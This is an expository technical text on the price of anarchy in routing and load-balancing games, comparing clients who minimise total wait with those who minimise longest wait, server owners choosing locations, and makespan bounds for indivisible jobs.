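With affine waits, two servers are enough to make the total for longest-wait clients as bad as it can get relative to the planner's best. Suppose one unit of work can go to a server whose wait equals its load or to one whose wait is always 1. Longest-wait clients put everything on the first server, for a total of 1. A planner sends half to each, for a total of $0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75$. The ratio is 4/3, and Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that tiny users cannot exceed it in any network with affine waits.

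The proof for separate servers is short. Let $\ell_j$ be the equilibrium loads and $m_j$ the planner's. Every longest-wait client uses the least delayed servers it can reach, so if the waits stayed fixed, switching to the planner's division could not lower its total. Adding this up over all clients gives

$$\sum_j \ell_j\,d_j(\ell_j) \;\le\; \sum_j m_j\,d_j(\ell_j).$$

When waiting time equals load, each term on the right is $m\ell$, which is at most $m^2 + \ell^2/4$ because $(m - \ell/2)^2$ is never negative. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the planner's total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total, so it is at most 4/3 of the planner's total. Multiplying the load by a slope or adding a constant delay does not change this bound.

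For total-wait clients, the same comparison uses marginal costs in place of waits. Each server then contributes an extra term to the right-hand side,

$$d_j'(\ell_j)\sum_i x_{ij}\,(y_{ij} - x_{ij}),$$

where $y_{ij}$ is client $i$'s share under the planner. When waiting time equals load, this term is at most $m^2/4$, because $xy - x^2$ never exceeds $y^2/4$. The right-hand side for one server is then at most

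$$m\ell + \tfrac14 m^2 \;\le\; m^2 + \tfrac13\ell^2,$$

so the equilibrium total is at most the planner's total plus a third of itself. This gives 3/2, the limit that Cominetti and colleagues had proved for affine waits.

Roughgarden and Schoppmann (2015), in *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games*, turned this kind of argument into a general method. Nguyen (2017), in *Game Efficiency through Linear Programming Duality*, restates the rule that if some numbers $\lambda$ and $\mu$ keep the right-hand side for every server at most $\lambda\,m\,d(m) + \mu\,\ell\,d(\ell)$, the price of anarchy is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$. Affine waits allow $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 1/3$, and no other pair gives a smaller upper bound.

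Roughgarden and Schoppmann also proved that the best limit obtained this way is tight for a large class of waiting functions, so 3/2 cannot be improved for splittable congestion games as a whole. These games include cases where work needs several servers at once, so the worst ratio on separate servers may be lower. Cominetti and colleagues' example with a shared server reaches 1.343 with the two constant waits that maximize the ratio. In that example, 94 equal clients are enough to push the ratio above 4/3, so the result does not depend on having infinitely many tiny ones.

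Nguyen extended the tight limit to coarse correlated equilibria, in which the clients' choices vary at random but no client would do better on average by fixing one split in advance. These equilibria can arise when clients learn from experience and never settle on one split.

With few clients, the limit is lower. For $n$ total-wait clients and affine waits, Cominetti and colleagues give

$$\frac{3n+1}{2n+2}.$$

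The worst-case guarantee for total-wait clients is 1 for a single client, who does what a planner would, and 7/6 for two. It reaches 4/3 at five clients, so it is weaker than the guarantee for longest-wait clients only when there are six or more.

The gap widens as waiting time rises more steeply with load. The limits below apply to any number of clients when waiting time is a polynomial in load with no negative coefficients.

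| Highest power in the waits | Longest-wait clients | Total-wait clients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2.55 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 5.06 |

When the highest power $b$ is at least 2, the limit for total-wait clients is $\big((1+\sqrt{b+1})/2\big)^{b+1}$. For longest-wait clients, the limit grows only in proportion to $b/\ln b$.

Another way to measure the loss is to compare the clients' total wait with the lowest total a planner could achieve with more work. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that the total wait of tiny users never exceeds the planner's best total for twice as much work, whatever the shape of the waits. According to Cominetti and colleagues, a third more work is enough for total-wait clients if waits are affine, but no fixed multiple is enough if waits can take any shape.

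The counterexample again has a crowd of tiny clients and one large client sharing a server. For example, the shared server could have no wait up to a load of 1 and a wait of 1 beyond that. The tiny clients have a combined weight of 0.95 and can also use their own server, which never has a wait. The large client has a weight of 0.1 and a private server with a wait of 2. In one equilibrium, all the tiny clients use the shared server, and the large client puts only 0.05 units there to keep it fast. Its other 0.05 units wait 2, for a total of 0.1. Even with ten times the work, a planner would send the tiny clients to their own server and the large client to the shared one, and nobody would wait. If the large client minimized its longest wait instead, it would put all its work on the shared server, which would drive some of the tiny clients away and also bring the total to zero.

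### Charging clients for the delay they ignore

A system operator could make total-wait clients account for the delay they cause others by charging for it. The charge per unit of work on a server is everyone else's load there multiplied by the slope of the wait, both measured at the planner's division. In the running example, the planner's division sends 1 unit of the flexible client's work to A, where the other client has 2 units, and 3 units to B, which has no other work. A charge of 2 per unit on A and nothing on B makes the client's marginal cost 6 on both servers, and the loads return to 3 and 3.

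These charges generally differ from client to client. When waits are affine and all clients must pay the same charge on a given server, Cominetti and colleagues recommend charging half the delay that a small extra unit of work causes to all work there. This does not always produce the best total, but it lowers the limit from 3/2 to 4/3, which is also the limit for longest-wait clients without charges.

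### Servers that receive random requests

Affine waits describe a fixed batch of work. When requests arrive at random, a server slows down sharply as it nears its capacity. If it has capacity $r$, receives work at rate $y$ and divides its time equally among the jobs present, a standard queueing formula gives an average time in the system of

$$\frac{1}{r-y}.$$

A job's time in the system includes its own service. The planner minimises the average number of jobs in the system, which is the sum of $y/(r-y)$ over the servers, where $y$ is the rate at which jobs arrive at a server and $r$ is the server's service rate.

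A total-wait client is a dispatcher that routes a stream of jobs to keep their average time low. If each job chooses its own server instead, the loads are the same as with longest-wait clients. Even an empty server takes time $1/r$ to complete a job, so a slow server resembles one with a fixed delay. A small number of dispatchers should therefore do better than jobs that choose for themselves, provided every dispatcher can reach every server.

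Suppose work arrives at rate 99 and there are two servers, one of capacity 100 and one of capacity 1. If each job goes to whichever server would finish it sooner, all jobs use the fast server. Each spends one unit of time there, the same as it would spend alone on the slow server, and there are 99 jobs in the system on average. A planner would send work to the slow server at a rate of 0.82. This nearly halves the time on the fast server, to 0.55, and cuts the average number of jobs to 58.5. But the few jobs on the slow server spend 5.5 units of time there, so the longest time on either server is more than five times what it was without the planner. Two equal dispatchers come very close to the planner's result, with 58.53 jobs on average.

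Haviv and Roughgarden proved in 2007 that when each job chooses its server, the ratio can be as high as the number of servers. Doncel, Ayesta and colleagues (2014) explain in *Is Price of Anarchy the Right Measure for Load-Balancing Games?* that the ratio approaches this limit only when one server's speed grows without bound relative to all the others. In the example above, where one server is 100 times as fast as the other, the ratio is 1.69. It approaches 2 as the fast server gets faster.

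The ratio has no upper limit if time is more expensive on some servers than on others. In *Load Balancing in Processor Sharing Systems*, Altman, Ayesta and Prabhu give each server its own cost per unit of time that a job spends there. Suppose two servers of capacity 1 have costs of 0.01 and 1, and work arrives at rate 0.99. Jobs that choose for themselves all use the cheap server, for a total cost of 0.99. Sending about 8 percent of the work to the expensive server would cut the total to 0.19. The ratio is therefore above 5, and it grows without bound as the cheap server gets cheaper.

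For dispatchers, Ayesta, Brun and Prabhu found in 2011 that the worst ratio grows like the square root of their number, however many servers there are. They also proved that, for a given amount of traffic, the system's total is highest when all dispatchers have equal shares. Doncel and colleagues sharpened the limit for farms with two speeds of server. With $K$ dispatchers and $S$ servers, the ratio is at most

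$$\min\!\left(\frac{K}{2\sqrt{K}-1},\; S\right).$$

As long as the number of servers is not the tighter limit, the loss is at most 9 percent for two dispatchers and 44 percent for five. For 100 dispatchers, the ratio can be as high as 5.3.

### Do the worst cases matter in practice?

Doncel and colleagues object that these ratios mislead operators of real server farms. The price of anarchy assumes the worst combination of servers and the worst traffic, but operators already know which servers they have, and those servers are usually fairly similar. Doncel and colleagues therefore keep the servers fixed and look for the worst traffic.

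One of their examples has 800 servers, with 200 of speed 6, 100 of speed 3, 300 of speed 2 and 200 of speed 1. With two or five dispatchers, the ratio stays below 1.07 at every level of traffic. For five dispatchers it is highest, at about 1.06, when traffic is a third of capacity. If every job chose its own server, the ratio in the same model would peak at about 1.18. Haviv and Roughgarden's worst case for 800 servers is 800.

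The peaks come just before the dispatchers start using a slower class of server that the planner already uses. The fixed-delay example behaves the same way. With longest-wait clients and a total weight of $W$, server B stays empty until $W$ reaches 1, although a planner would use it from 0.5. At $W = 1$ the system's total is 1 and the planner's is 0.875, a ratio of 1.14. Beyond that, the loss stays at exactly 0.125 while the totals grow, so the ratio falls to 1.04 at $W = 2$ and 1.002 at $W = 10$.

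For a fixed number of dispatchers, Doncel and colleagues proved that the ratio approaches 1 as traffic nears capacity, contrary to the common belief that selfish routing is most harmful when the system is nearly full. If every job chooses its own server, some loss remains near capacity, about 11 percent in the 800-server farm. For two classes of server, they proved that the ratio is worst at exactly the traffic level where the slow class comes into use. They only conjecture that having two classes is the worst case.

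The ratio becomes very high only when server speeds differ enormously. Suppose one server is 100 times as fast as each of 999 others and every job chooses its own server. By Doncel and colleagues' formula, the ratio is at most 5.5, and even a server 100 million times as fast brings it only to about 830. Still, for any given difference in speed, a farm with one very fast server and many slow ones produces the highest ratio, so it is the layout to avoid.

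Road traffic follows a similar pattern. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019), in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, cite studies of Boston, London and New York in which the ratio is 1 in light traffic, fluctuates in moderate traffic and returns to 1 as traffic grows. For affine waits and a single start and destination, they prove that the ratio is highest at a level of traffic where drivers start or stop using some route.

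Skowron and Rzadca also found little loss in their network of organisations with fixed delays between servers. If all servers have the same speed and all delays are equal, the possible loss is proportional to the delay divided by the time a server needs to process its load. In their experiments, which drop these assumptions, the loss stayed below 15%.

These results mostly concern clients that can all reach the same servers. The loss in the running example arises because the clients are tied to different servers, and heavier traffic does not reduce it. If both clients double their weight, every load doubles, and the system's total is 74 instead of the planner's 72. This is still 2.8 percent above the best total, as it was before the doubling. An operator with clients like these therefore cannot count on heavy traffic to remove the loss.

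## Predicting where server owners locate under each client objective

So far we have treated server locations as fixed. In practice, someone chooses them, and often gains from attracting work. Economists have studied this kind of competition since 1929, when Harold Hotelling asked where two shops on a main street would open if customers always went to the nearer one. In Elon Kohlberg's 1983 model, customers also dislike queues, so each customer's choice depends on everyone else's. Krogmann and colleagues' 2021 model keeps the queues but replaces the street with a graph, where a client either can reach a server or cannot.

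### Owners move first

Each of $k$ owners picks a node of the graph for its one server, and several owners may pick the same node. The clients then divide their weight among the servers on their own or linked nodes and reach an equilibrium. Each owner wants as much load as possible on its server, while the clients try to avoid load.

A placement is stable if no owner could move alone and have a higher load after the clients settle into a new equilibrium. The placement and the clients' responses together form a subgame perfect equilibrium.

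For both kinds of client, each placement leads to only one set of loads, which polynomial-time algorithms compute, so an owner can predict the result of any move. Checking whether a placement is stable is also manageable, because ten owners on a graph of 100 nodes have only 990 single moves to check. Finding a stable placement is harder because the same owners have $100^{10}$ possible placements, and the clients' objective matters in this search.

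### Two owners on four nodes

Krogmann and colleagues (2022) give a small example with two server owners and four nodes in a row. The clients on nodes 1 to 4 have weights 3, 2, 7 and 1. Each client can use a server on its own node or the next one, except the last, which can use only node 4. A server on node 2 can attract at most 5 units of work, one on node 3 at most 9, and one on node 4 at most 8. A server on node 1 can attract at most 3, and its owner can always do better by moving to another node.

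Suppose the clients minimise their total wait. Owner P is on node 3 and owner Q on node 4. Only P's server is within reach of the client of weight 2, and only Q's is within reach of the client of weight 1. The client of weight 7 can use both, and it equalises load plus own share. If it sends $x$ to P, then

$$2 + 2x = 1 + 2(7 - x),$$

so $x = 3.25$. P has a load of 5.25 and Q has 4.75.

Q can do better on node 2. The client of weight 3 can then reach only Q's server, and the client of weight 7 can reach only P's. The client of weight 2 can reach both and sends all its work to Q, where the load plus its own share is $5 + 2 = 7$. This equals the same sum at P, $7 + 0 = 7$. Q's load is now 5 and P's is 7.

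P responds by moving to node 4, where it serves the clients of weights 7 and 1 for a load of 8. Q still has 5, but node 3 is now free. If Q moves there, it gets 5.25 and P drops to 4.75. The owners are then back in their starting positions with their roles swapped, and P's best move is to node 2.

The other placements are no more stable. The table leaves out node 1.

| Nodes | Loads, total-wait clients | Profitable move | Loads, longest-wait clients | Profitable move |
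|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 5.25, 4.75 | 4 to 2, for 5 | 5, 5 | none |
| 2 and 3 | 5, 7 | 3 to 4, for 8 | 5, 7 | 3 to 4, for 8 |
| 2 and 4 | 5, 8 | 2 to 3, for 5.25 | 5, 8 | none |
| 2 and 2 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2 to 4, for 8 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2 to 4, for 8 |
| 3 and 3 | 4.5, 4.5 | 3 to 2, for 5 | 4.5, 4.5 | 3 to 2, for 5 |
| 4 and 4 | 4, 4 | 4 to 3, for 5.25 | 4, 4 | 4 to 3, for 5 |

When clients minimize their longest wait, the owners can settle on nodes 3 and 4. The client of weight 7 sends 3 units to node 3 and 4 units to node 4, so both servers have a load of 5. Neither owner would get more than 5 by moving. Placing the servers at nodes 2 and 4 is also stable and serves all 13 units of work, whereas nodes 3 and 4 leave out the client of weight 3.

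The whole difference between the two predictions comes from a quarter of a unit. A total-wait client divides its work more evenly than a longest-wait client, so the server with more captive work keeps a higher load. Longest-wait clients cancel that advantage by sending that server less work. On nodes 3 and 4, total-wait clients therefore make node 3 slightly better than node 2, and node 4 slightly worse.

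Both outcomes persist when the weights change slightly. With total-wait clients, the owners still have no stable placement if the client on node 1 has any weight strictly between 2.75 and 3.25. With longest-wait clients, the placements at nodes 2 and 4 and at nodes 3 and 4 are both stable when that weight is 3. Of these two, only the first remains stable if the weight rises to 3.1, and only the second if it falls to 2.9.

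### Why longest-wait clients let owners settle

Krogmann and colleagues prove that, in the 2021 model, a stable placement always exists with longest-wait clients. They list the servers' loads from lowest to highest and compare two lists by the first entry where they differ. Every profitable move by an owner makes the list larger in this ordering. Because there are finitely many placements, any sequence of profitable moves must end in a stable placement, wherever the owners start.

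The list grows because, when an owner P gains by moving, other servers may lose load, but none of them ends up with less than P's new load.

To see this, take the servers that lose load, and among them the group that ends up lowest. These servers have not moved, so they have the same clients within reach as before. Some client must therefore have shifted work from a server $R$ in the group to a server $S$ outside it. Write $\ell$ for loads before the move and $\ell'$ for loads after it. If $S$ is not P's server, then

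$$\ell'_S \le \ell'_R < \ell_R \le \ell_S.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the client now uses $S$ when it could use $R$. The right-hand one holds because the client previously used $R$ when it could have used $S$. So $S$ has also lost load, and its new load is no higher than the group's, which means $S$ belongs to the group. This is a contradiction unless $S$ is P's server, in which case P's new load is at most $\ell'_R$.

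Entries below P's new load can therefore only rise, and P's own entry does rise. Entries that started higher may fall, but not below P's new load, so they come too late in the list to matter.

The argument fails for total-wait clients at the step that closes the cycle. When Q moves from node 2 to node 3, its load rises from 5 to 5.25, while P's falls from 8 to 4.75, so the sorted list decreases from (5, 8) to (4.75, 5.25). The client of weight 7 has moved 3.25 units to Q's server, leaving it more loaded than P's. A longest-wait client would never do this.

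In *Two-Sided Facility Location Games*, Krogmann (2024) calls the loss of stability "quite surprising", given how little the model had changed. He also notes that nobody knows how quickly owners reach a stable placement by following their best moves, even when clients minimise their longest wait.

### Deciding whether a stable placement exists

Some systems with total-wait clients have stable placements, but Krogmann and colleagues prove in the 2022 paper that deciding whether a given system has one is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the Independent Set problem, which asks whether a graph contains $k$ nodes with no link between any two of them. This problem is NP-hard even if no node has more than three links.

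Each node of that graph becomes a location with no work of its own, and each link becomes a client of weight 1.75 that can use the locations at both its ends. Locations with fewer than three clients get extra clients of the same weight, so every location can attract exactly $3 \times 1.75 = 5.25$. An owner gets the full 5.25 only if nobody else is on the same location or a neighbouring one. Otherwise it shares at least one client and gets at most 4.375. The construction also includes $k$ separate copies of the four-node example and has $2k$ owners.

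If the graph contains $k$ nodes with no links between them, $k$ owners can take those locations and get 5.25 each, while each of the other owners takes node 3 in its own copy and gets 9. This placement is stable because an owner that left its location to enter one of the copies would get at most 5.

Now suppose it has no such set. The owners outside the copies who get more than 4.375 occupy unlinked nodes, so there are at most $k - 1$ of them. Any other outside owner would do better by entering a copy with at most one competitor, where it can get at least 5. Such a copy exists because the other $2k - 1$ owners cannot put two in each of the $k$ copies. A stable placement would therefore have at least $k + 1$ owners in the copies, so some copy would hold two or more. If it held exactly two, they would never settle. If it held three or more, one of them would get at most a third of the copy's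 13 units and would leave for a less crowded copy.

A stable placement therefore exists exactly when the $k$ unlinked nodes do, so a fast test for one would also be a fast test for the other. The four-node example prevents a stable placement whenever too many owners have nowhere better to go.

### Pretending that clients split evenly

When no placement is fully stable, we can look for one that no owner gains much by leaving. A placement is $\alpha$-approximate if no owner can increase its load by more than a factor of $\alpha$ by moving alone. In the four-node example, the best choice is nodes 2 and 4, where the only profitable move raises an owner's load from 5 to 5.25, so the smallest possible $\alpha$ is 1.05.

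Krogmann and colleagues show that a 3-approximate placement always exists with total-wait clients. Their method replaces the clients with simpler ones that divide their work equally among all the servers they can reach, however crowded those are. Suppose a client of weight $w$ has $c$ servers within reach. It contributes

$$w\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1c\right)$$

to a total taken over all clients. An owner who comes within reach of a client as its $c$th server gains $w/c$ in load, and the client's contribution rises by the same amount. The total therefore goes up by exactly what a moving owner gains, and a placement with the highest total is stable for these simpler clients.

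Now let the real clients back in. Two things can happen when an owner P moves away from this placement.

If P ends up with the highest load of all, each client sends it at most an even share, because a total-wait client sends the least to the most loaded server it can reach. P's new load is then at most what even splitting would give it. The least loaded owner could also have moved to P's new location and received at least half that amount, but had no reason to, so P's new load is at most twice the lowest load under even splitting. Real clients favour emptier servers, so the lowest load under real clients is at least as high as under even splitting, and P at most doubles its load.

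If some other server $S$ ends up with more load than P, we can bound P's new load by treating the move as removing P's server and then putting it back elsewhere. Removing it sends its work to the other servers, so $S$ gains at most P's old load. Putting it back cannot raise the load on $S$. Before the move, $S$ had at most twice P's load, because the highest and lowest loads were within a factor of 2 under even splitting and real clients only narrow the gap. So $S$ ends up with at most three times P's old load, and P's new load is less than that of $S$.

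Finding an exactly stable placement for the simpler clients can be slow. The problem is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any in a large family of problems of finding a solution that no small change improves. The algorithm therefore moves an owner only if its load would grow by a factor of at least $1 + \varepsilon$. It makes on the order of $k^2 \log k/\varepsilon$ moves and stops at a placement that is $(3 + 2\varepsilon)$-approximate for the real clients.

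In the four-node example, the method does much better than its guarantee. If clients split evenly, owners at nodes 3 and 4 get loads of 5.5 and 4.5, and neither can gain by moving. With real clients, an owner could gain at most about 5.3 percent by moving from there. Sharing node 3 is also stable under even splitting, but with real clients one of the owners could gain 11 percent by leaving.

Krogmann and colleagues also construct a case where the method is off by almost a factor of 2. In one version with 101 owners, one owner serves only an isolated client of weight 1. The other 100 form ten groups of ten, and each has a captive client of weight 1.8. Each group also shares one client of weight 1, and all ten shared clients can reach an empty location in the middle. If the isolated owner moved to the middle, clients who split evenly would send it a total of 0.91, less than the 1 it already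 has, so it stays. Total-wait clients would send it 1.79, because the servers they use now are much busier. This figure approaches 2 as the groups get larger and more numerous.

They conjecture that 2-approximate placements always exist and that their algorithm finds them, but nobody appears to have settled the question. Their hardness result extends to approximate placements only for $\alpha$ close to 1, which leaves a wide gap between the approximation factors they have ruled out and those they can guarantee.

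### How much work goes unserved

Competition between server owners can leave some clients without a server in reach, but Krogmann and colleagues prove by contradiction that a stable placement always covers at least half as much client weight as the best placement.

Suppose a stable placement covers weight $W$ and the best placement covers more than $2W$. The best placement then covers more than $W$ from clients that the stable one misses, and at least one of its $k$ locations can reach more than $W/k$ of that work. Some owner in the stable placement has a load of at most $W/k$. This owner would gain by moving to that location, because the missed clients within reach have no other server and would give it all their work. This contradicts stability. The proof does not depend on how clients choose between servers, so the price of anarchy for coverage is at most 2 for longest-wait clients, for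 total-wait clients when a stable placement exists, and for clients who split evenly.

The last case is useful when no placement is stable with total-wait clients. Because coverage depends only on where the servers are, a placement that is stable under even splitting also covers at least half of the best possible weight with total-wait clients, though some owners may then want to move.

The limit of 2 is almost exact. Suppose there are $k$ owners and one central location that can reach $kx + 1$ clients of weight 1. Elsewhere there are $k - 1$ separate groups of $x$ clients, each with a location that reaches the whole group. If all the owners choose the central location, each gets $x + 1/k$, slightly more than the $x$ available anywhere else. This is the only stable placement. A planner would put one server in the centre and one in each group, which covers

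$$\frac{(2k-1)x + 1}{kx + 1}$$

times as much weight. The ratio approaches $2 - 1/k$ as $x$ grows. With ten owners and $x = 10$, for instance, the owners cover 101 clients and a planner covers 191. Since no better equilibrium exists, this loss cannot be blamed on owners who settled on the wrong one.

A planner would also have trouble finding the placement with the highest coverage, because the problem is NP-hard regardless of the clients' objective. High coverage does not mean short waits, because a client counts as served even if its only server is badly overloaded.

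The guarantee for coverage relies on owners moving first. *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations* (Krogmann, Lenzner and Skopalik, 2025) studies a later game in which both sides choose locations at the same time. Millers want many bakers and few rival millers at their location, and bakers want many millers and few rival bakers. Millers can go anywhere, while each baker has its own list of possible locations. A stable state always exists, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds one. The best stable state serves more than half as many bakers as the best possible arrangement, but the worst stable state can be worse than that arrangement by a factor equal to the number of bakers.

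An example with one miller shows why. Suppose ten bakers can all reach a common market, but each stays at a separate location of its own, and the miller joins one of them. The miller would find only one baker at any of the other nine locations and none at the market. A baker who went to the market alone would find no miller. So nobody moves, and nine bakers go without flour. If the miller could move first and count on the bakers to follow, it would go to the market.

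### Clients who cannot split their work

In the 2024 model of Krogmann and colleagues, clients cannot divide their work, and one placement of servers can lead to several client equilibria with different loads. Owners therefore cannot always predict the loads that a placement will produce.

If all clients have equal weight, a stable placement still exists. The proof again uses the sorted list of loads, but it must handle ties. When three equal clients share two servers, one server gets two clients and the other gets one, and either server can be the one with two. If ties are always broken in favour of the owner who has just moved, the owners can keep moving forever while the list stays at (1, 2). To avoid this, Krogmann and colleagues choose a new client equilibrium after each move, favouring the servers that already had the most work. Every profitable move then makes the list larger.

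When clients have unequal weights, there may be no stable arrangement of owners. Suppose two owners compete for three clients. A client of weight 3 can use locations 1, 2 and 3, a client of weight 2 can use only location 2, and a client of weight 1 can use only location 3. The client of weight 3 goes to the server with less other work, which gives these loads when the owners choose different locations.

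| Locations | Loads | Profitable move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3, 2 | 1 to 3, for 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 2, 4 | 2 to 1, for 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 3, 1 | 3 to 2, for 2 |

If two owners choose the same location, they share too little work for both to stay there. If the large client could split its work, locations 2 and 3 would be stable under either objective. The loads would be 3 and 3 if the client minimized its longest wait, and 3.25 and 2.75 if it minimized its total wait. In this example, the instability comes from moving 3 units all at once.

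Owners can also gain more by moving than in the four-node example. Krogmann and colleagues construct cases where, in every placement, some owner can multiply its load by almost the golden ratio, about 1.618, by moving. For any smaller factor, it is NP-complete to decide whether there is a placement where no owner can gain more than that factor. They do not know whether a placement within the golden ratio always exists. The only general guarantee they give is a factor of $k$, the number of owners. It holds when all the owners share the location with the most work within reach and the clients choose among them at random, because each owner then gets $1/k$ of the largest load that any location could offer.

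The price of anarchy for coverage is exactly 2 here, slightly above the $2 - 1/k$ of the earlier example. The extra loss comes from clients who are indifferent between servers. Suppose each of $k$ owners serves one client of weight 1 in a well-connected centre, and each of these clients can also reach an outlying location with one unserved client of weight 1. An owner who moves to an outlying location gains the unserved client but may lose its old one, who can join any server in the centre without waiting longer. The owner's load would then still be 1, so it has no reason to move, and half the clients remain without a server. If longest-wait clients could split their weight between servers, they would even out the loads, and the moving owner would have a load of $1 + 1/k$.

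## Judging equilibria of indivisible jobs by both measures

A client whose only work is one indivisible job must put the whole job on one server. In the model that Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced, it then waits for that server's entire load. If the job has length $p_i$ and the load is $\ell_j$, the client's longest wait is $\ell_j$ and its total wait is $p_i\,\ell_j$. Since $p_i$ is fixed, the same server is best under either objective, so longest-wait and total-wait clients have exactly the same equilibria.

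The planner still has to choose. *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (2007) calls the sum of the players' costs utilitarian and the largest cost egalitarian. With indivisible jobs there are also two ways to take the sum, because the planner can count each job's wait once, or once for every unit of work in the job. If server $j$ has $n_j$ jobs, the three possible scores are

$$\max_j \ell_j, \qquad \sum_j n_j\,\ell_j, \qquad \sum_j \ell_j^2.$$

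The last is the planner's total from the sections on divisible work. The two sums agree when every job has length 1.

### The same jobs, two equilibria

A job of length $p$ gains by moving from server $j$ to server $k$ only if $\ell_k + p < \ell_j$. An equilibrium can therefore have unequal loads, as long as the gap between any two servers is no larger than the smallest job on the busier one.

Suppose two identical servers run jobs of lengths 2, 2, 1 and 1. If each server gets one long and one short job, both loads are 3 and no job would finish sooner by moving. If the long jobs share one server and the short jobs share the other, the loads are 4 and 2. This is also an equilibrium, because a long job that moved would raise the other server's load from 2 to 4 and finish no sooner. The table shows the scores for both equilibria, and for a similar pair with two jobs of length 3 and six of length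 1 on three servers.

| Equilibrium | Makespan | Sum of waits, per job | Sum of waits, per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 1}, {2, 1} | 3 | 12 | 18 |
| {2, 2}, {1, 1} | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| {3, 1}, {3, 1}, {1, 1, 1, 1} | 4 | 32 | 48 |
| {3, 3}, {1, 1, 1}, {1, 1, 1} | 6 | 30 | 54 |

On two servers, pairing the long jobs raises the makespan by a third but leaves the per-job sum at 12, the lowest possible. On three servers, the two measures rank the equilibria differently. The equilibrium with a makespan of 6 is as bad by that measure as a pure equilibrium on three identical servers can be, but no assignment has a lower per-job sum.

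A long job delays everything on its server. A planner who gives every job equal weight wants few jobs to share a server with a long one, and so keeps long jobs away from short ones. A planner who weights jobs by length, or looks only at the makespan, wants level loads, which usually means mixing long and short jobs.

### How bad the makespan can be

An equilibrium is pure if every client picks a definite server. To see that a pure equilibrium always exists, list the server loads from highest to lowest. When a client gains by moving its job, both servers involved end up with less load than the server it left had before, so the first entry that changes in the list goes down. Since there are finitely many assignments, such moves must eventually stop, and they stop at a pure equilibrium. The moves never raise the makespan, so if they start from an assignment with the best possible makespan, the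 equilibrium they reach has it too.

The worst pure equilibrium on $m$ identical servers is also easy to bound. Let $L$ be the highest load. If that server has only one job, the planner can't do better than $L$ either. Otherwise its shortest job has length at most $L/2$. That job does not want to move, so every other server has a load of at least $L/2$, and the total work is at least

$$L + (m-1)\frac{L}{2} = \frac{(m+1)L}{2}.$$

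The best makespan is at least the total work divided by $m$, which gives

$$L \;\le\; \frac{2m}{m+1}\,\text{OPT} \;=\; \Big(2 - \frac{2}{m+1}\Big)\text{OPT},$$

where OPT is the planner's best makespan. The bound goes back to Finn and Horowitz (1979), in *A linear time approximation algorithm for multiprocessor scheduling*. It is exact for every number of servers. With two jobs of length $m$ and $m(m-1)$ jobs of length 1, the long jobs can share a server while every other server has $m$ short jobs. The makespan is then $2m$, and the planner's is $m+1$. For $m = 2$ this is the four-job example.

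Graham's bound for list scheduling, $2 - 1/m$, is slightly weaker. In his example, jobs of lengths 1, 1 and 2, assigned in that order to two servers, produce loads of 3 and 1. This is not an equilibrium if each client waits for its server's whole load to finish, because the short job on the busier server could move and wait 2 instead of 3.

### Unequal speeds and restricted access

The limit of 2 no longer holds when servers differ in speed. With two servers the loss is still modest. Suppose their speeds are 1.618 and 1, and the two jobs have lengths 1.618 and 1, the sizes that Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou use in their example. A planner puts the long job on the fast server, and both jobs finish at time 1. If the jobs are swapped, the long job takes 1.618 on the slow server. It gains nothing by moving to the fast one, where it would finish at $2.618/1.618 = 1.618$, so it stays. With $m$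 servers, according to earlier results that Chen and Huang collect, the ratio for pure equilibria grows no faster than $\log m/\log\log m$, and no faster than the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest speeds.

Restricted access produces the same growth even when all servers are identical and all jobs have length 1. Suppose a server has four jobs, and each could move to its own server one level down, which has three jobs. Each of those three jobs could move to its own server with two jobs, and so on down to empty servers. A job that moved from a load of 4 to a load of 3 would raise the new load to 4, so it would gain nothing, and the same holds at every level. A planner would move every job down one level, leaving at most one job on each server and reducing the makespan from 4 to 1.

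This example needs 65 servers. Starting with ten jobs at the top gives a ratio of 10 but needs nearly ten million. The number of servers grows like the factorial of the ratio, so the ratio grows like $\log m/\log\log m$, the fastest growth possible for pure equilibria with restricted access. (Chen and Huang's summary lists this rate under mixed equilibria, where the ratio can grow slightly faster.)

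On unrelated servers, there is no limit to how much worse an equilibrium can be than the best assignment, even with two servers. Suppose one job needs 1 unit of time on server A and 1,000 on B, and another needs 1,000 on A and 1 on B. If each is on its slow server, each waits 1,000, and neither gains by moving alone because it would then wait 1,001. If they swapped servers, each would wait 1.

### When clients choose at random

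In a mixed equilibrium, clients may choose their servers at random, as in the coin-tossing game that started this line of research. If all four clients in the example toss a coin, the expected makespan is 4.25, which is worse than in either pure equilibrium, and the expected per-job sum rises from 12 to 15.

Individual clients do not fare so badly. At any mixed equilibrium, a client's expected wait is no longer than the average of what it would expect on each of the $m$ servers. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou work this average out as

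$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_k p_k + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big)p_i,$$

which is the expression from Graham's proof, and again at most $2 - 1/m$ times the best makespan. The limit on each client's expected wait in the coin-tossing game therefore holds at every mixed equilibrium on identical servers. The expected makespan can be much higher because, with many servers, there is usually one that too many clients happened to pick.

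| Servers | Worst makespan ratio, pure | Worst makespan ratio, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Two, identical | 4/3 | 3/2 |
| $m$, identical | $2 - 2/(m+1)$ | grows like $\log m/\log\log m$ |
| $m$, different speeds | grows like $\log m/\log\log m$ | grows like $\log m/\log\log\log m$ |
| $m$, identical, restricted access | grows like $\log m/\log\log m$ | grows like $\log m/\log\log\log m$ |
| Unrelated | no limit | no limit |

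A pure equilibrium on identical servers is thus much safer than a mixed one. Which kind to expect depends on whether clients can see the loads before they choose. Clients who can see the loads and move one at a time reach a pure equilibrium, by the argument about sorted loads.

### Jobs that pass through several stages

In December 2025 Chen and Huang bounded the makespan for jobs that pass through several stages and join the least loaded server at each. Servers within a stage are identical and take jobs in order of arrival. The worst makespan is between $2 - 1/m$ and $3 - 1/m$ times the best, where $m$ is now the number of servers in the largest stage.

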